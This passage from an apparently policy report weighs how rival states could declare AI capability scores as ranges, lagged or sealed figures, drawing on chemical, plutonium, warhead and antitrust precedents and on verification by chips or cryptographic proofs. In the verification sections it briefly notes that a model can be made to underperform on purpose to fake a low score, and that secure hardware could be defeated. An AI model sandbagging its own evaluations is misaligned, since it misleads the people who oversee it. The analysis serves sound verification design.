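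An announcement of the first breakthrough proves to the other competitor that the breakthrough is possible, which encourages it. The competitor also learns that it is behind, which may make it give up.

If the organiser announces every success at once, silence becomes bad news, because it means that both competitors have failed so far. Suppose each initially puts the chance that the first breakthrough is possible at 50%, and that if it is possible, one competitor working flat out would need a year on average. After a year of hearing nothing, each competitor's estimate drops to 12%. If the organiser had promised to keep quiet, each would know only about its own failure, and the estimate would be 27%. (This assumes that the second breakthrough takes so long that nobody would have won yet anyway.)

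Bimpikis and colleagues find that competitors keep trying for longer when the organiser never announces partial progress, so the contest is more likely to succeed. Immediate announcements make a successful contest finish sooner, because nobody gives up unaware that the other has made progress. The best of the policies they compare is a silent period, in which the organiser says nothing until a fixed date, then reveals all progress so far and announces any later progress at once. In their model, a silent period with a suitable date and prizes always beats immediate disclosure. It also beats permanent silence if the second stage of the contest is very long and success looked unlikely enough at the start.

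Silent periods also work well near the end of a contest, when everyone knows the goal is achievable. A competitor that learns it is behind may then quit, so the organiser wants to delay the news. Bimpikis and colleagues argue this informally and don't state it as a theorem.

The organiser in this model wants as much effort as the prize money can buy. Two states that fear an accident may want less effort, so they can't simply copy the organiser's best policy. By inference from the model, delay could keep a race going, because a state that would have given up on learning that its rival was ahead, or that neither side was making progress, carries on without that information.

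Whether a laggard would give up at all depends on the prize. With immediate announcements, it stays in after the other's first breakthrough if:

R ≥ (c/μ) × (1 + (2μ + r)/λ)

R is the final prize, c the yearly cost of full effort, λ and μ the yearly rates at which full effort produces the first and second breakthroughs, and r the yearly discount on future gains. With c = 1, λ = 1, μ = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the laggard needs a prize of at least 4.2 to continue, while the leader needs only 2. A government that considers AI vital to its security would presumably value the prize far above either figure, so it would not quit whether the news came promptly or late.

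The model also assumes an organiser that sees everyone's progress and keeps to its announced policy, but rival states have no such organiser. The model's silent period ends on one date for all results, so it resembles a yearly report more than a rolling lag, in which each score comes out exactly a year after its measurement.

Other contest models differ on whether disclosure increases or reduces effort. Chen and Liu (2024), in *Chasing Contests*, give one contestant a head start and compare announcing the chaser's first breakthrough with hiding it until the end. The chaser never stops earlier when the organiser hides it. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that competitors put in more total effort when they can see each other's efforts. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2015), in *Contests for Experimentation*, find that immediate disclosure makes innovation most likely if the winner takes the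 whole prize, but that hiding successes can do better if the organiser also changes how the competitors share it. These results don't settle whether releasing AI scores late would slow a race between states.

### Sealing a score until later

A lag gives a state time to change its mind about what to report. If its rival turns out to be stronger than expected, it may want to have been stronger too. A standard cryptographic technique, called a commitment, prevents such rewriting:

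1. On the day of the test, the state writes a record containing the score, the test and its edition, the settings, the date and a long random number.
2. It runs the record through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of fixed length. This string is the record's fingerprint. Changing a single digit of the record produces a completely different one.
3. It publishes the fingerprint at once and keeps the record secret.
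4. When the lag ends, it hands over the record.
5. The rival runs the record through the same formula and checks that the fingerprints match.

The random number stops the rival from working out the score by trial and error. An ECI score between 140 and 180, given to one decimal place, has only 401 possible values. Without the random number, a rival that knew the rest of the record could calculate the fingerprint for each value almost instantly and see which one matched.

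A match proves that the state hasn't changed the record, but the record may have been false from the start. A state that writes down 155 for a model that scored 163 will pass the check a year later.

The state could also seal several records on the same day, with scores of 155, 160 and 165, and later open whichever suits it. To prevent this, the two governments would have to agree on one fingerprint per state per date. They would also have to agree on the settings before the test, because a state can get very different true scores from one model. GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but 17.5% with little reasoning effort and 99.9% with OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. In Lyptus Research's hacking study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours when it could process two million tokens (small pieces of text) and 10.5 hours with ten million. At the study's doubling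 time, that difference equals ten months of progress.

The technique doesn't force a state to open its record, but it lets a state open one early, which may be its main advantage over an ordinary lag. If a rival accuses the state of hiding a jump, the state can open last month's record immediately, and the rival will know that the figure wasn't made up in response. No state is publicly known to have sealed an AI score, so this use is an inference from how the cryptography works.

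### Releasing a score early if it crosses a threshold

Two governments could also agree in advance when a score must come out early. Suppose scores normally appear after a year, but a state must disclose a score within a month if it is more than five points above the projection. If the state's latest declared score is 150 and its projected score is now 165, it must disclose any score above 170 early. As long as it discloses nothing, a rival that trusts it can conclude that its best model scored no more than 170 at the last test. The lag then hides less, because the rival has an upper limit as well as a projection.

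The margin has to allow for ordinary error. On the five dates in the table of projections, a margin of two points would have nearly caused a false alarm in September 2026, while a margin of five would not have come close. A five-point margin would also have flagged o1 in December 2024, which beat the projection at the old rate by 8.5 points. But it would not have flagged the rise on ARC-AGI-3, because the ECI hardly departed from its trend. Governments that worry about a particular ability would need a separate threshold for it.

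Early release, like any warning of a jump, requires a state to disclose its progress when it has the most to lose by doing so. The state could lose less by announcing only that it has crossed the threshold and keeping the score sealed until the usual date. It could also avoid triggering early release by delaying the test, so the rule would have to state how soon after training a new model must be tested.

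## How have rivals limited the detail of declarations before?

Governments have used all three methods before, though not for AI. Chemical producers report ranges, nine governments agreed to report rounded national totals of their civil plutonium, and nuclear-armed states have published ceilings or old totals for their warheads. In competition law, US officials once specified how old and how thoroughly pooled data had to be before rival firms could safely share them.

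### Chemical production in five ranges

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 3 lists those that industry makes in bulk but that could also be used as weapons or to make them. Phosgene, for example, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The Convention lets companies make these chemicals, but governments have to declare who makes them and where.

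The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a government to declare any site where a plant made more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the previous year, or is expected to in the next. The government gives the site's owner and address, the building, the chemical and its purpose, but it reports the amount only as one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000.

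A site could increase its output from 11,000 to 99,000 tonnes without its declared range changing. If the AI time horizon doubles every four months, a range whose upper limit is ten times its lower limit could hide up to about 13 months of a state's progress.

The ranges mainly protect companies. A competitor that knew a plant's exact output could estimate its market share and spare capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators, and protecting trade secrets was one of their main concerns.

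Other governments can request a list of sites from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections. The list gives each site's name, address, main activities and chemicals, but not the quantity range or the purpose. A rival can learn which site makes phosgene, but not roughly how much. The United States and China have no such intermediary for AI, so a declared range would go directly to the rival.

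Each government must also report how much of each chemical the whole country produced, imported and exported, and these national totals aren't given as ranges. If only one site in the country makes a chemical, the production total practically reveals that site's output.

The most useful feature of the ranges is the boundary at 200 tonnes. A site that makes more than this is eligible for routine inspection, so the OPCW can tell from the range alone whether it may send inspectors. Whether the site made 450 tonnes or 900 doesn't affect that decision, and it matters little to the inspectors once they arrive, because their particular aim is to check that the site has no Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that includes nerve agents.

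By analogy, two governments that agreed on stronger safeguards for any model above 170 would need a band edge at 170, but could space the other edges far apart. However, an edge with consequences gives people a reason to stay just below it. A company could hold a site's output at 195 tonnes to avoid inspection, and a state could stop a test early or submit a weaker version of a model.

Inspections are light in any case. The OPCW gives at least five days' notice, a visit normally lasts no more than 24 hours, and inspectors see records only if the host government agrees. A country can receive no more than 20 inspections a year, or three plus 5% of its declared sites if that is lower. The count includes sites that make certain other chemicals. A country with 100 sites can therefore receive at most eight inspections a year, and one with 1,000 sites at most 20, an average of one per site every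 50 years.

### Did the chemical declarations work?

The exact figures have caused the best-documented trouble. When one member ships a Schedule 3 chemical to another, both governments report the quantity, and the two reports don't always match. The UK government's *Aggregate National Data Electronic Declarations for Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals* reports that the members decided in October 2002 to make their figures more consistent. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) still found that mismatches made the trade hard to track. The 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013) has an annex of about 25 pages on resolving such mismatches.

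The five ranges have stayed as the negotiators wrote them, which is weak evidence that inspectors can work with them. Mistakes in shipment reports get noticed because two governments report every shipment, but only one government reports a site's output, so a wrong range could go unnoticed unless inspectors happened to visit.

The Convention also requires governments to declare the past year's production within 90 days of the year's end, and the OPCW publishes a list of those that have filed. OPCW (2026) lists China among the governments that had declared their 2025 activities by 31 March, the last day allowed. China has been much less punctual in reporting its plutonium.

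### Plutonium, to the nearest 100 kilograms

Plutonium from reactors can go into new reactor fuel or into bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that a state needs about eight kilograms for a first bomb. In the early 1990s, the countries with the largest civil stocks worried about how fast those stocks were growing and about the plutonium that would come from dismantled warheads. They began meeting under the IAEA's auspices in December 1992, and five years later nine of them adopted common guidelines: Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States.

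The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (1998) contains guidelines under which each government publishes its national holdings of civil plutonium as of 31 December. The government divides its holdings into four categories, such as plutonium in store at reprocessing plants and plutonium in finished fuel, and rounds to the nearest 100 kilograms. For amounts under 50 kilograms, it need only say so. Governments also estimate the plutonium in their spent fuel, to the nearest 1,000 kilograms.

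Rounding a plutonium stock to the nearest 100 kilograms can hide up to 50 kilograms, enough for six bombs. That is a tiny fraction of the 140.9 tonnes the United Kingdom stores, but it could be the entire stock of a country that has just started separating plutonium. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Guidelines for the Management of Plutonium (INFCIRC/549)* (2004, revised in 2010), a review of the scheme, points out that governments should know their stocks to well within 100 kilograms. The rounding therefore withholds information that governments have.

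A difference in accounting can change a declared figure far more than rounding does. About a tenth of civil plutonium is plutonium-241, half of which decays into another element in roughly 13 years. A government that adjusts its accounts for this decay would report about 5% less after 13 years than one that doesn't. On a stock of 100 tonnes, the difference is five tonnes, or 50 times the unit to which governments round. The guidelines' reporting form doesn't require governments to state whether they have made the adjustment.

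The scheme leaves out military plutonium, and China and Russia reserved the right to leave out surplus military plutonium too until they transferred it to peaceful uses. China also didn't commit to estimating how much plutonium was in its spent fuel. These limits protect military secrets more than commercial ones.

Germany has not reported the plutonium that its electricity companies hold abroad, and the Institute for Science and International Security attributes this more to a lack of central accounting than to unwillingness. A government could have the same difficulty declaring AI scores if its companies didn't have to tell it about their unreleased models.

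### Late reports and missing ones

The guidelines set no deadline for publication, and the delay has varied, according to the IAEA's list of the declarations. Switzerland's figures for the end of 2023 came out on 24 January 2024, just over three weeks later. Japan usually takes seven to ten months. China's figures for the end of 1999 came out in September 2002, together with those for the following two years.

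Every report repeats the previous year's figures in brackets, which helps fill the gap if a government misses a year, but not if it stops reporting altogether. The United States didn't submit a report for 2023, but its report for 2024 includes some of the missing data, according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts.

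China has stopped publishing declarations of its civil plutonium. It declared its first separated civil plutonium, 13.8 kilograms, for the end of 2010, and IPFM's *Countries* records that this had grown to 40.9 kilograms by the end of 2016. China could have reported both amounts as "less than 50 kilograms", so it was giving more detail than the guidelines required. As of March 2026, IPFM was still missing China's declarations for every year from 2017 to 2024.

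The reports stopped at about the time China started building a fast-breeder reactor, a type that can produce weapons-grade plutonium. The Japan Times (2023) reported that US officials expected the reactor to help China increase its stockpile of warheads as much as fourfold in 12 years. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, thought the programme might well be purely civilian, but the missing reports made him nervous.

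When a state that declares regularly misses a report, its rivals have more to interpret than if it had never declared anything. The same would presumably be true of AI scores, so a government might hesitate to start declaring them if it expected to want to stop.

The other eight governments have kept reporting, with some delays and omissions, and outsiders can partly check their figures against one another. Japan reports that it owns 21.7 tonnes of plutonium stored in the United Kingdom and 14.1 tonnes in France. The United Kingdom reports holding 24.1 tonnes of foreign plutonium and France 14.45 tonnes, so both totals are large enough to include Japan's. Governments declared about 379 tonnes of civil plutonium for the end of 2024, of which international inspectors safeguard only 146. For most of the rest, the declarations are the main official information that outsiders have.

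China has filed its chemical declarations on time but has missed plutonium reports, which suggests that states comply better with a treaty that sets a deadline than with voluntary guidelines that don't. But plutonium is more sensitive, so a binding rule on it might have kept China from joining.

### Warhead ceilings and old totals

A declared ceiling is a range that starts at zero. The United Kingdom used to publish two ceilings, one for its whole stockpile and one for the warheads available for use. In 2010 it announced plans to cut the stockpile from no more than 225 warheads to no more than 180 by the mid-2020s. In its Integrated Review of March 2021, the government abandoned that goal, raised the ceiling to 260, and stopped publishing how many warheads were available for use or deployed. It reasoned that ambiguity would complicate a potential attacker's calculations.

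Many people took the new ceiling as a plan to build up to 260 warheads, and British diplomats had to explain that it was neither a target nor the current total. A state that declares a range of AI scores would face the same difficulty if its rival planned for the top of the range. The misreading may have suited the British government, which wanted potential attackers to be unsure.

France was more open for a while. In 2015, President Hollande put its arsenal at 300 warheads and gave the number of missiles that carried them. President Macron reversed this policy in a speech on 2 March 2026, announcing that France would increase its arsenal and stop publishing its size.

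The United Kingdom announced a possible nuclear build-up and less openness together, and so did France. China's plutonium reports stopped shortly before its nuclear expansion became widely known. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the motives may have differed. Still, they are a warning for AI declarations, because a state about to make a jump in capability would have a similar reason to stop reporting.

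The United States has published exact warhead totals, but irregularly. In 2010 it disclosed that its military stockpile had held 5,113 warheads the previous September. The first Trump administration later stopped the yearly releases. The Biden administration resumed them in October 2021, reporting 3,750 warheads for September 2020. It published no newer figure until July 2024, when it reported 3,748 for September 2023.

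The total changed by only two warheads in those three years, so the delays hid almost nothing about the size of the stockpile. A rival still relying on the 2020 figure would have lacked only the assurance that no build-up was under way. We therefore can't infer from these delays how a rival would react to late news of something that changes quickly.

### What was lost with New START

The New START treaty of 2010 gave Russia and the United States much more detail about each other than it gave the public. Twice a year, each sent the other a database of its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers, broken down by base. They also notified each other when a weapon moved or changed status, exchanged recordings of the signals from some missile tests, and could each carry out 18 inspections a year. The public saw little more than three totals for Russia's forces. In the last totals both sides supplied,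 for September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads and the United States declared 1,420, under a limit of 1,550.

These exact-looking totals depended on how the treaty counted. A bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs or missiles it could carry. Warheads in storage or on short-range weapons didn't count. The two governments could accept these simplifications because they knew about them and applied them to both sides. A shared AI test might work the same way, as long as its errors didn't favour one side's models.

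The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. In *No Losers*, Perkovich describes arms control as already precarious before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. A year later, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency arrangements, and the United States withheld its own data in response. The legal duty to exchange data ended when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

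The treaty probably reassured the two governments while it lasted. Perkovich thinks it stabilised their competition and made the security environment more predictable. Without mutual restraints, he argues, China, Russia and the United States tend to assume the worst and prepare for conflict. But the data stopped when relations were at their worst, which was when both sides had the most reason to want it.

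India and Pakistan have kept up a much smaller exchange. Under a 1988 agreement, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they exchange lists of where these are. The lists do not show how many warheads each side has. That may help explain why the exchange has survived several crises, although each side also benefits directly from the promise not to attack.

### What competition law allowed, and why it changed

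Governments that negotiate over arms usually hope that sharing information will make rivalry less intense. Competition authorities fear that it will have this effect on firms, which can raise prices together without discussing it if they know one another's current prices. But some sharing is harmless or useful. A hospital, for example, may want to know whether it pays its nurses the going rate.

In their *Statements of Antitrust Enforcement Policy in Health Care* of 1996, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the surveys of prices and wages that they would not normally challenge. A survey had to meet all of these conditions:

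- A third party, such as a consultant, a university or a trade association, managed it.
- The data from the participants were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published statistic, and none accounted for more than 25% of it by weight.
- Nobody who received the results could work out what a particular provider charged or paid.

The agencies called this a "safety zone". A survey outside the zone wasn't necessarily illegal, but the agencies might look at it more closely. The agencies had written the conditions for health care, but firms in other industries adopted them too.

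The numerical conditions are easier to satisfy than the last one. If the five AI models that average 160 came from five developers, each would account for 20% of the average, and a university could publish it after three months. But four of the models have public scores, so the rival could still calculate the fifth by subtraction. An average of two states' scores could never qualify, because each state would contribute half.

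The Justice Department withdrew the policy on 3 February 2023, and the FTC followed on 14 July. The department called it outdated and too permissive on information sharing. In a speech on 2 February, Doha Mekki, a senior official in the department's antitrust division, argued that data analysis, machine learning and pricing algorithms can make even old data valuable to competitors. She also warned that an exchange through a third party can do as much harm as a direct one.

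Her argument resembles Vaynman's point that AI makes it harder for a state to know which details it needs to hide. Both suggest that a fixed rule about the age or pooling of data becomes less safe as analysis improves. Neither the withdrawal nor the speech included data on how often firms had identified one another in surveys that met the conditions, so we can't say how badly the old rule had failed.

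A Justice Department lawsuit from September 2023 shows what the authorities were worried about. It targeted Agri Stats, a company that collected detailed figures from meat processors and sold reports on them back to the industry. In earlier lawsuits, buyers of chicken had alleged that processors could recognise one another in the reports even without names. States would have even more incentive to try to identify one another, and they would have intelligence agencies to help.

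The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, also from 2023, don't offer a fixed safety zone of this kind. Under the guidelines, pooled data are less likely to cause concern if individual companies are hard to recognise in them. The same is true of old data if they no longer indicate what a company will do. How old they have to be depends on the market, including how often companies renegotiate their prices.

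This approach suits AI better than a three-month delay for everything, because the delay a leading state needs depends on the size of its lead, which can change. Two governments could review the length of the delay every year instead of fixing it permanently, but each review would give them something new to argue about.

### From tonnes and warheads to AI scores

Warhead and plutonium stocks usually change slowly enough for an old figure to remain useful. IPFM compiled the plutonium figures below, which cover the stocks each state owns. The last row assumes that the time horizon doubles every four months.

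| Quantity | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US warhead stockpile | 3,750 (September 2020) | 3,748 (September 2023) | −0.05% in three years |
| British civil plutonium | 116.8 tonnes (2023) | 116.8 tonnes (2024) | 0% in one year |
| Russian civil plutonium | 64.9 tonnes (2023) | 66.1 tonnes (2024) | +1.8% in one year |
| French civil plutonium | 96.25 tonnes (2023) | 99.25 tonnes (2024) | +3.1% in one year |
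| AI time horizon | 4 hours | 32 hours | +700% in one year |

China's plutonium is an exception, since its declared stock tripled between 2010 and 2016. That is still much slower than the time horizon, which triples in just over six months. Even the timetable of the best-run of these schemes would therefore be too slow for AI. The Convention allows 90 days for chemical declarations, a delay that would leave an AI score nearly four points behind on the ECI.

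An AI score also depends more on how it is measured. States can disagree about which warheads to include or whether to allow for radioactive decay, but once they agree on a rule, it can last for decades. AI tests stop being useful much sooner, as METR's have. Two governments would have to renegotiate their tests every year or so, perhaps while one of them was pulling ahead.

Some of the paperwork would transfer easily to AI. The plutonium form's column for the previous year would be even more useful there if each government also ran its old model on the new test. Suppose a state declares 160 one year and 172 the next, and its old model scores 165 on the new test. The rival can see that five of the 12 points came from the change of test and seven from progress. The state would have to keep the old model in working order, but it would reveal nothing about its methods.

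The two governments could catch errors early by both testing models that anyone may download, just as the importer and exporter of a chemical both report the same shipment. If American testers gave Kimi K3 a score of 157 and Chinese testers gave it 162, the governments would know that a five-point gap between their secret models might be due to the testing. They could look for the cause without disclosing a score for any secret model.

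## Would a rival believe an inexact declaration, and can it be checked?

Two governments can test the same public model to see whether they measure capability in the same way, but this doesn't show whether either is honest about its secret models. A rival has only the declaring state's word for those models' scores, unless the two sides find a way to check them.

### What a rival can believe without proof

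Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much of such a claim a listener can believe. In their model, a speaker knows a figure between 0 and 1 and reports on it to a listener, who then acts. The listener wants to match the true figure, but the speaker wants the listener to act as if the figure were higher by an amount b. In the textbook version used here, every figure is equally likely, and each side's loss is the square of the distance between the action it wanted and the action the listener took.

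Suppose a rival knows only that a state's best secret model scores between 140 and 180 on the ECI. If b is 0.05, the state wants to look two points stronger than it is, or about seven weeks of progress. It might hope that this would deter pressure, but fear that a bigger exaggeration would make the rival speed up.

Exact figures can't stay believable even if a state wants its rival to overestimate its score by only two points. If the rival took the figures at face value, a state at 163 would declare 165. The rival would learn to subtract two points, and the state would then have to declare 167 for the same effect. Ranges can stay believable because a state can exaggerate only by claiming the next range up, and for most scores, that would make the rival's estimate higher than the state wants.

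The edges have to lie where a state gains nothing by moving up. The rival acts on the middle of whatever range it hears. A state exactly on an edge wants the rival to act on a figure b above that edge, so the middles of the two neighbouring ranges must be equally far from that point. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, part of a game theory course at MIT, derives the condition for this, which amounts to:

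width of the upper range = width of the lower range + 4b

If there are N ranges, their widths add up to 1:

N × width of the lowest range + 2N(N − 1)b = 1

The lowest range must have some width, so 2N(N − 1)b must be below 1, where N is the number of ranges. Dean (2017) derives an equivalent limit in *Cheap Talk*. When b is 0.05, the expression equals 0.6 for three ranges and 1.2 for four, so a declaration can use at most three ranges if a rival is to believe it.

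| Range on the scale from 0 to 1 | Same range on the ECI | Width in ECI points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.13 | 140 to 145.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.13 to 0.47 | 145.3 to 158.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.47 to 1 | 158.7 to 180 | 21.3 |

A state at 163 can therefore convince its rival only that it is in the top range, which is more than 21 points wide. Declaring "163" adds nothing, because a state at 160 could declare the same number. In this model, only the range that a message stands for matters, so the speaker could, as Dean remarks, use the names of football teams instead. Without verification, an exact figure may carry no more information than a range.

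An unchecked declaration may even give the rival less information than a band it can check. The three ranges leave the rival with a typical error (standard deviation) of about 5 points, compared with 11.5 if it hears nothing and 2.9 if it hears an honest ten-point band. But states that want to look two points stronger wouldn't use ten-point bands honestly. A state at 159 wants the rival to act on 161, which is closer to the middle of "160 to 170" (165) than to the middle of "150 to 160" (155). Any state in the top two points of a band would claim the next one up, and a rival that expected this would stop taking the edges literally.

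If b reaches 0.25, or ten points on this scale, the rival cannot believe a declaration even if it uses only two ranges. For the rival to believe a declaration that uses ten ranges, b would have to be below 0.0056, less than a quarter of a point.

For a state that wants to look weaker, the order of the ranges reverses, with edges at about 0.53 and 0.87 and the widest range at the bottom. In both cases, the claim that most states would like to make is also the vaguest.

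The declaring state doesn't benefit from this vagueness. In the textbook model, Wolitzky notes, both sides do better on average when more information gets through. An honest state therefore has its own reason to want its declaration checked, though the model leaves out the harm a rival could do with an accurate figure.

Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof and replaced it, but the theorem was correct. How well it describes two governments is less certain. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, points out that a listener may always ignore cheap talk, even if both sides want the same thing. He also shows that cheap talk conveys no information if the speaker would prefer a higher reaction whatever the truth is. This would apply to a state that always wanted to look as strong as possible, and to any state whose interests were directly opposed to its rival's.

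Real declarations might also be more credible than they are in the cheap-talk model, where lying carries no penalty. A rival with spies may catch a lie, and a state that expects to declare every year then risks having its later declarations disbelieved.

Sobel describes work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a speaker can credibly report which of two figures is higher, but not how high either is. By analogy, a rival might believe "our models are better at biology than at hacking" while doubting any score, though it would also learn where the state is weaker.

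### When a state can prove its score

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of theory, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. Proof rules out lying in those models, but speakers end up revealing far more than most of them would like.

Suppose states that declare "150 to 160" all want to look strong and could all prove their exact scores. If none does, the rival's best guess is 155. A state at 160 can raise that guess by five points, so it proves its score. The rival now knows that a state offering no proof is below 160, and lowers its guess. That gives a state at 159 even more reason to prove its score, then a state at 158, and so on down the range. In the end, the rival assumes that any state offering no proof is at 150. Economists call this unravelling. A state at 152 would have preferred that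 nobody prove anything, but once the others have, it must prove its score too or look weaker than it is.

If states wanted to look weak instead, a state at 150 would prove its score first, and rivals would eventually take silence to mean a score of 160.

In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove that she plays at least at a certain level by playing, but she can't prove that she plays no better, because the listener may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. AI tests have the same limitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

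A state that wants to look strong needs to prove only a minimum score. If it proves that it can score at least 157, the rival can conclude that it scores exactly 157, since it would have proved more if it could. A state that wants to look weak would have to prove a maximum, such as a score of no more than 150, and it can't. Unravelling is therefore a danger mainly when states want to impress each other. When they want to reassure each other, for example by correcting an overestimate or showing restraint, the difficulty is that they can't prove enough.

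Sobel adds that the process depends on the speaker and listener ranking the possible scores in the same order. If the rival doesn't know whether a state wants to look strong or weak, it can't tell what silence means. The rival also has to know that the state was able to prove its score. The United States misread silence in this way when it took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons.

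Two governments that wanted to keep reporting scores as bands could agree that neither may prove anything more precise than its band. They would treat volunteering an exact score as a breach, even if the score was good news for the rival, because one such disclosure puts pressure on any state that stays silent. The rule would be easier to keep if the checking process never produced an exact score that a state could show to others. A sealed declaration should also contain only the band, since a state could otherwise open it later to prove its exact score.

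A rule that states report only inexact scores can't cover released models, because anyone can measure their scores. For an unreleased model, a state could get around the rule by publishing results on a well-known benchmark. The rule would have to ban that too, and the government would have to impose the ban on its companies.

### Plutonium behind a barrier

Weapons scientists have already designed a device that examines a secret object and reports only whether it passes. In 1996, the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the two countries place plutonium from their weapons programmes under lasting international monitoring. Some of it was still in classified forms, such as warhead components, and the IAEA's usual instruments would have revealed secrets to inspectors. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, describes the conflict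 between giving inspectors no chance of learning design secrets and enabling them to reach a credible and independent conclusion.

The experts first looked for an instrument that couldn't pick up anything classified. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they found none. They settled on ordinary, intrusive instruments inside what they called an information barrier, a combination of shielding, electronics and procedures that would let out only a pass or fail result.

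Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, list what the device had to establish:

- The container holds plutonium.
- The plutonium contains less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, which is typical of weapons material.
- The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

The three parties had not yet set the threshold in 2001, and Langner and colleagues expected it to vary from one stock of plutonium to another. An inspector would learn that a container held more plutonium than the threshold, but not how much more.

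The device was deliberately primitive. It had no hard drive, its software was stored in read-only memory, and it kept measurements only in memory that went blank without power. If anyone broke into it during a classified measurement, a separate circuit would cut the power and erase the data. The operator could press a few switches and read a yes or a no.

This protected the secrets but made the device hard to trust. Inspectors normally test an instrument on a sample whose contents they know. Here they couldn't use real weapon parts without learning what was in them, and unclassified plutonium might be quite unlike the plutonium in those parts. The designers partly addressed this with an open mode, in which inspectors could measure unclassified samples and see all the raw data. The measuring equipment received no signal of which mode was on, so it should have worked the same way in both. Even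 so, Langner and colleagues call gaining confidence in the device one of the approach's greatest challenges.

Two American prototypes had intermittent faults in secure mode that never appeared in open mode, and the secure mode hid the information engineers needed to find the cause. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host country private access to error codes, with a barrier to stop the host from tampering with the measurement.

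Shea recalls that Russia and the United States were close to a model agreement by November 2001, but the new governments in both countries were less interested in it. They ended the Trilateral Initiative in September 2002. Its working group had found no technical obstacle to inspections, yet neither country signed an agreement to use the method. According to Smith's *AVNG*, the United States paid for the final device, and a Russian weapons institute built and demonstrated it. The demonstration took place in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. In *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation still counts the method among the initiative's most important achievements.

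A check on an AI band could give the same kind of output, with "does the model score at least 160?" in place of "is there enough plutonium?" But the plutonium device tested for something that a state couldn't easily fake, since lead doesn't pass as plutonium. A low AI score is easier to fake, because the owner of a model that could score 175 can make it score below 160 on purpose.

### Checking a band inside a chip

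The closest AI equivalent of the information barrier is a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip that keeps data hidden even from the computer's owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose running tests inside one. The chip would run only code that both governments had approved in advance. This would hide the rival's test questions from the state being tested and the model's weights from the rival.

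The approved code could easily be written to produce a band, though Scher and Thiergart don't discuss this. It would run the test, calculate the score, compare it with the agreed band edges, release only the band, such as "160 to 170", and erase the rest. The chip would sign this result with its own secret key, so that the rival could tell it came from the chip and not from an official.

The chip could also calculate and sign a fingerprint of the weights and code. If the state later ran the model for real work in another sealed environment, the rival could compare the two fingerprints to check that it was the same model. Scher and Thiergart considered this mostly solved in principle, but expected it to take one to four years to be ready for use.

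Scher and Thiergart were more doubtful about the chips. In late 2024, this protection worked on Nvidia's H100 only if the model ran on a single chip, but large models need several. Newer products may have removed that limit. The more serious weakness is that Nvidia hadn't designed the protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and nobody had tested AI chips thoroughly enough in the real world to be confident in their security. Scher and Thiergart assume an attacker with the resources of a state, and a state declaring its own score would have the chip in its own building. If it extracted the secret key, it could sign any band it liked. They warn that even the basic guarantees could take several years if the flaws in existing hardware can't be fixed.

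A rival would also worry that the declaring state might steal the test questions and train its AI on them. The rival could limit the damage by using new questions each time, but the two sides would then have to agree that the new test was as hard as the old one.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, one side convinces the other that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The state would first publish a fingerprint of the model's weights. It would then run the test and produce a proof that a model with this fingerprint scored between 160 and 170 on these questions. The rival could check the proof on its own computers without learning the weights or the exact score.

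The main drawback is that producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model, and the amount grows with the size of the model and the length of its answers. Leading models are very large, and the tests that still challenge them often require hours of work with outside tools. Proving only a random sample of answers would take less computing but give a less precise estimate of the score, which matters if the score lies near the edge of a band.

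Lower-tech methods are available sooner. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could sit beside the developers during a test, or that a verifier could repeat part of it in a data centre that both sides trust. Inspectors need to see enough to be sure the right model is running, and what they see may be secret. A more speculative option is for the two governments to build an AI system together that would examine the model and report only the agreed result. Both sides would have to trust that system, including its ability to resist the tricks people use to make AI systems misbehave. A state can report its own results immediately, but Scher and Thiergart think this provides very little confidence on its own.

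### The best model, tested with full effort

A perfect chip or proof would show that a particular model got a particular result, but the state could still have a better model elsewhere. The fingerprint only links a tested model to one the rival already knows about.

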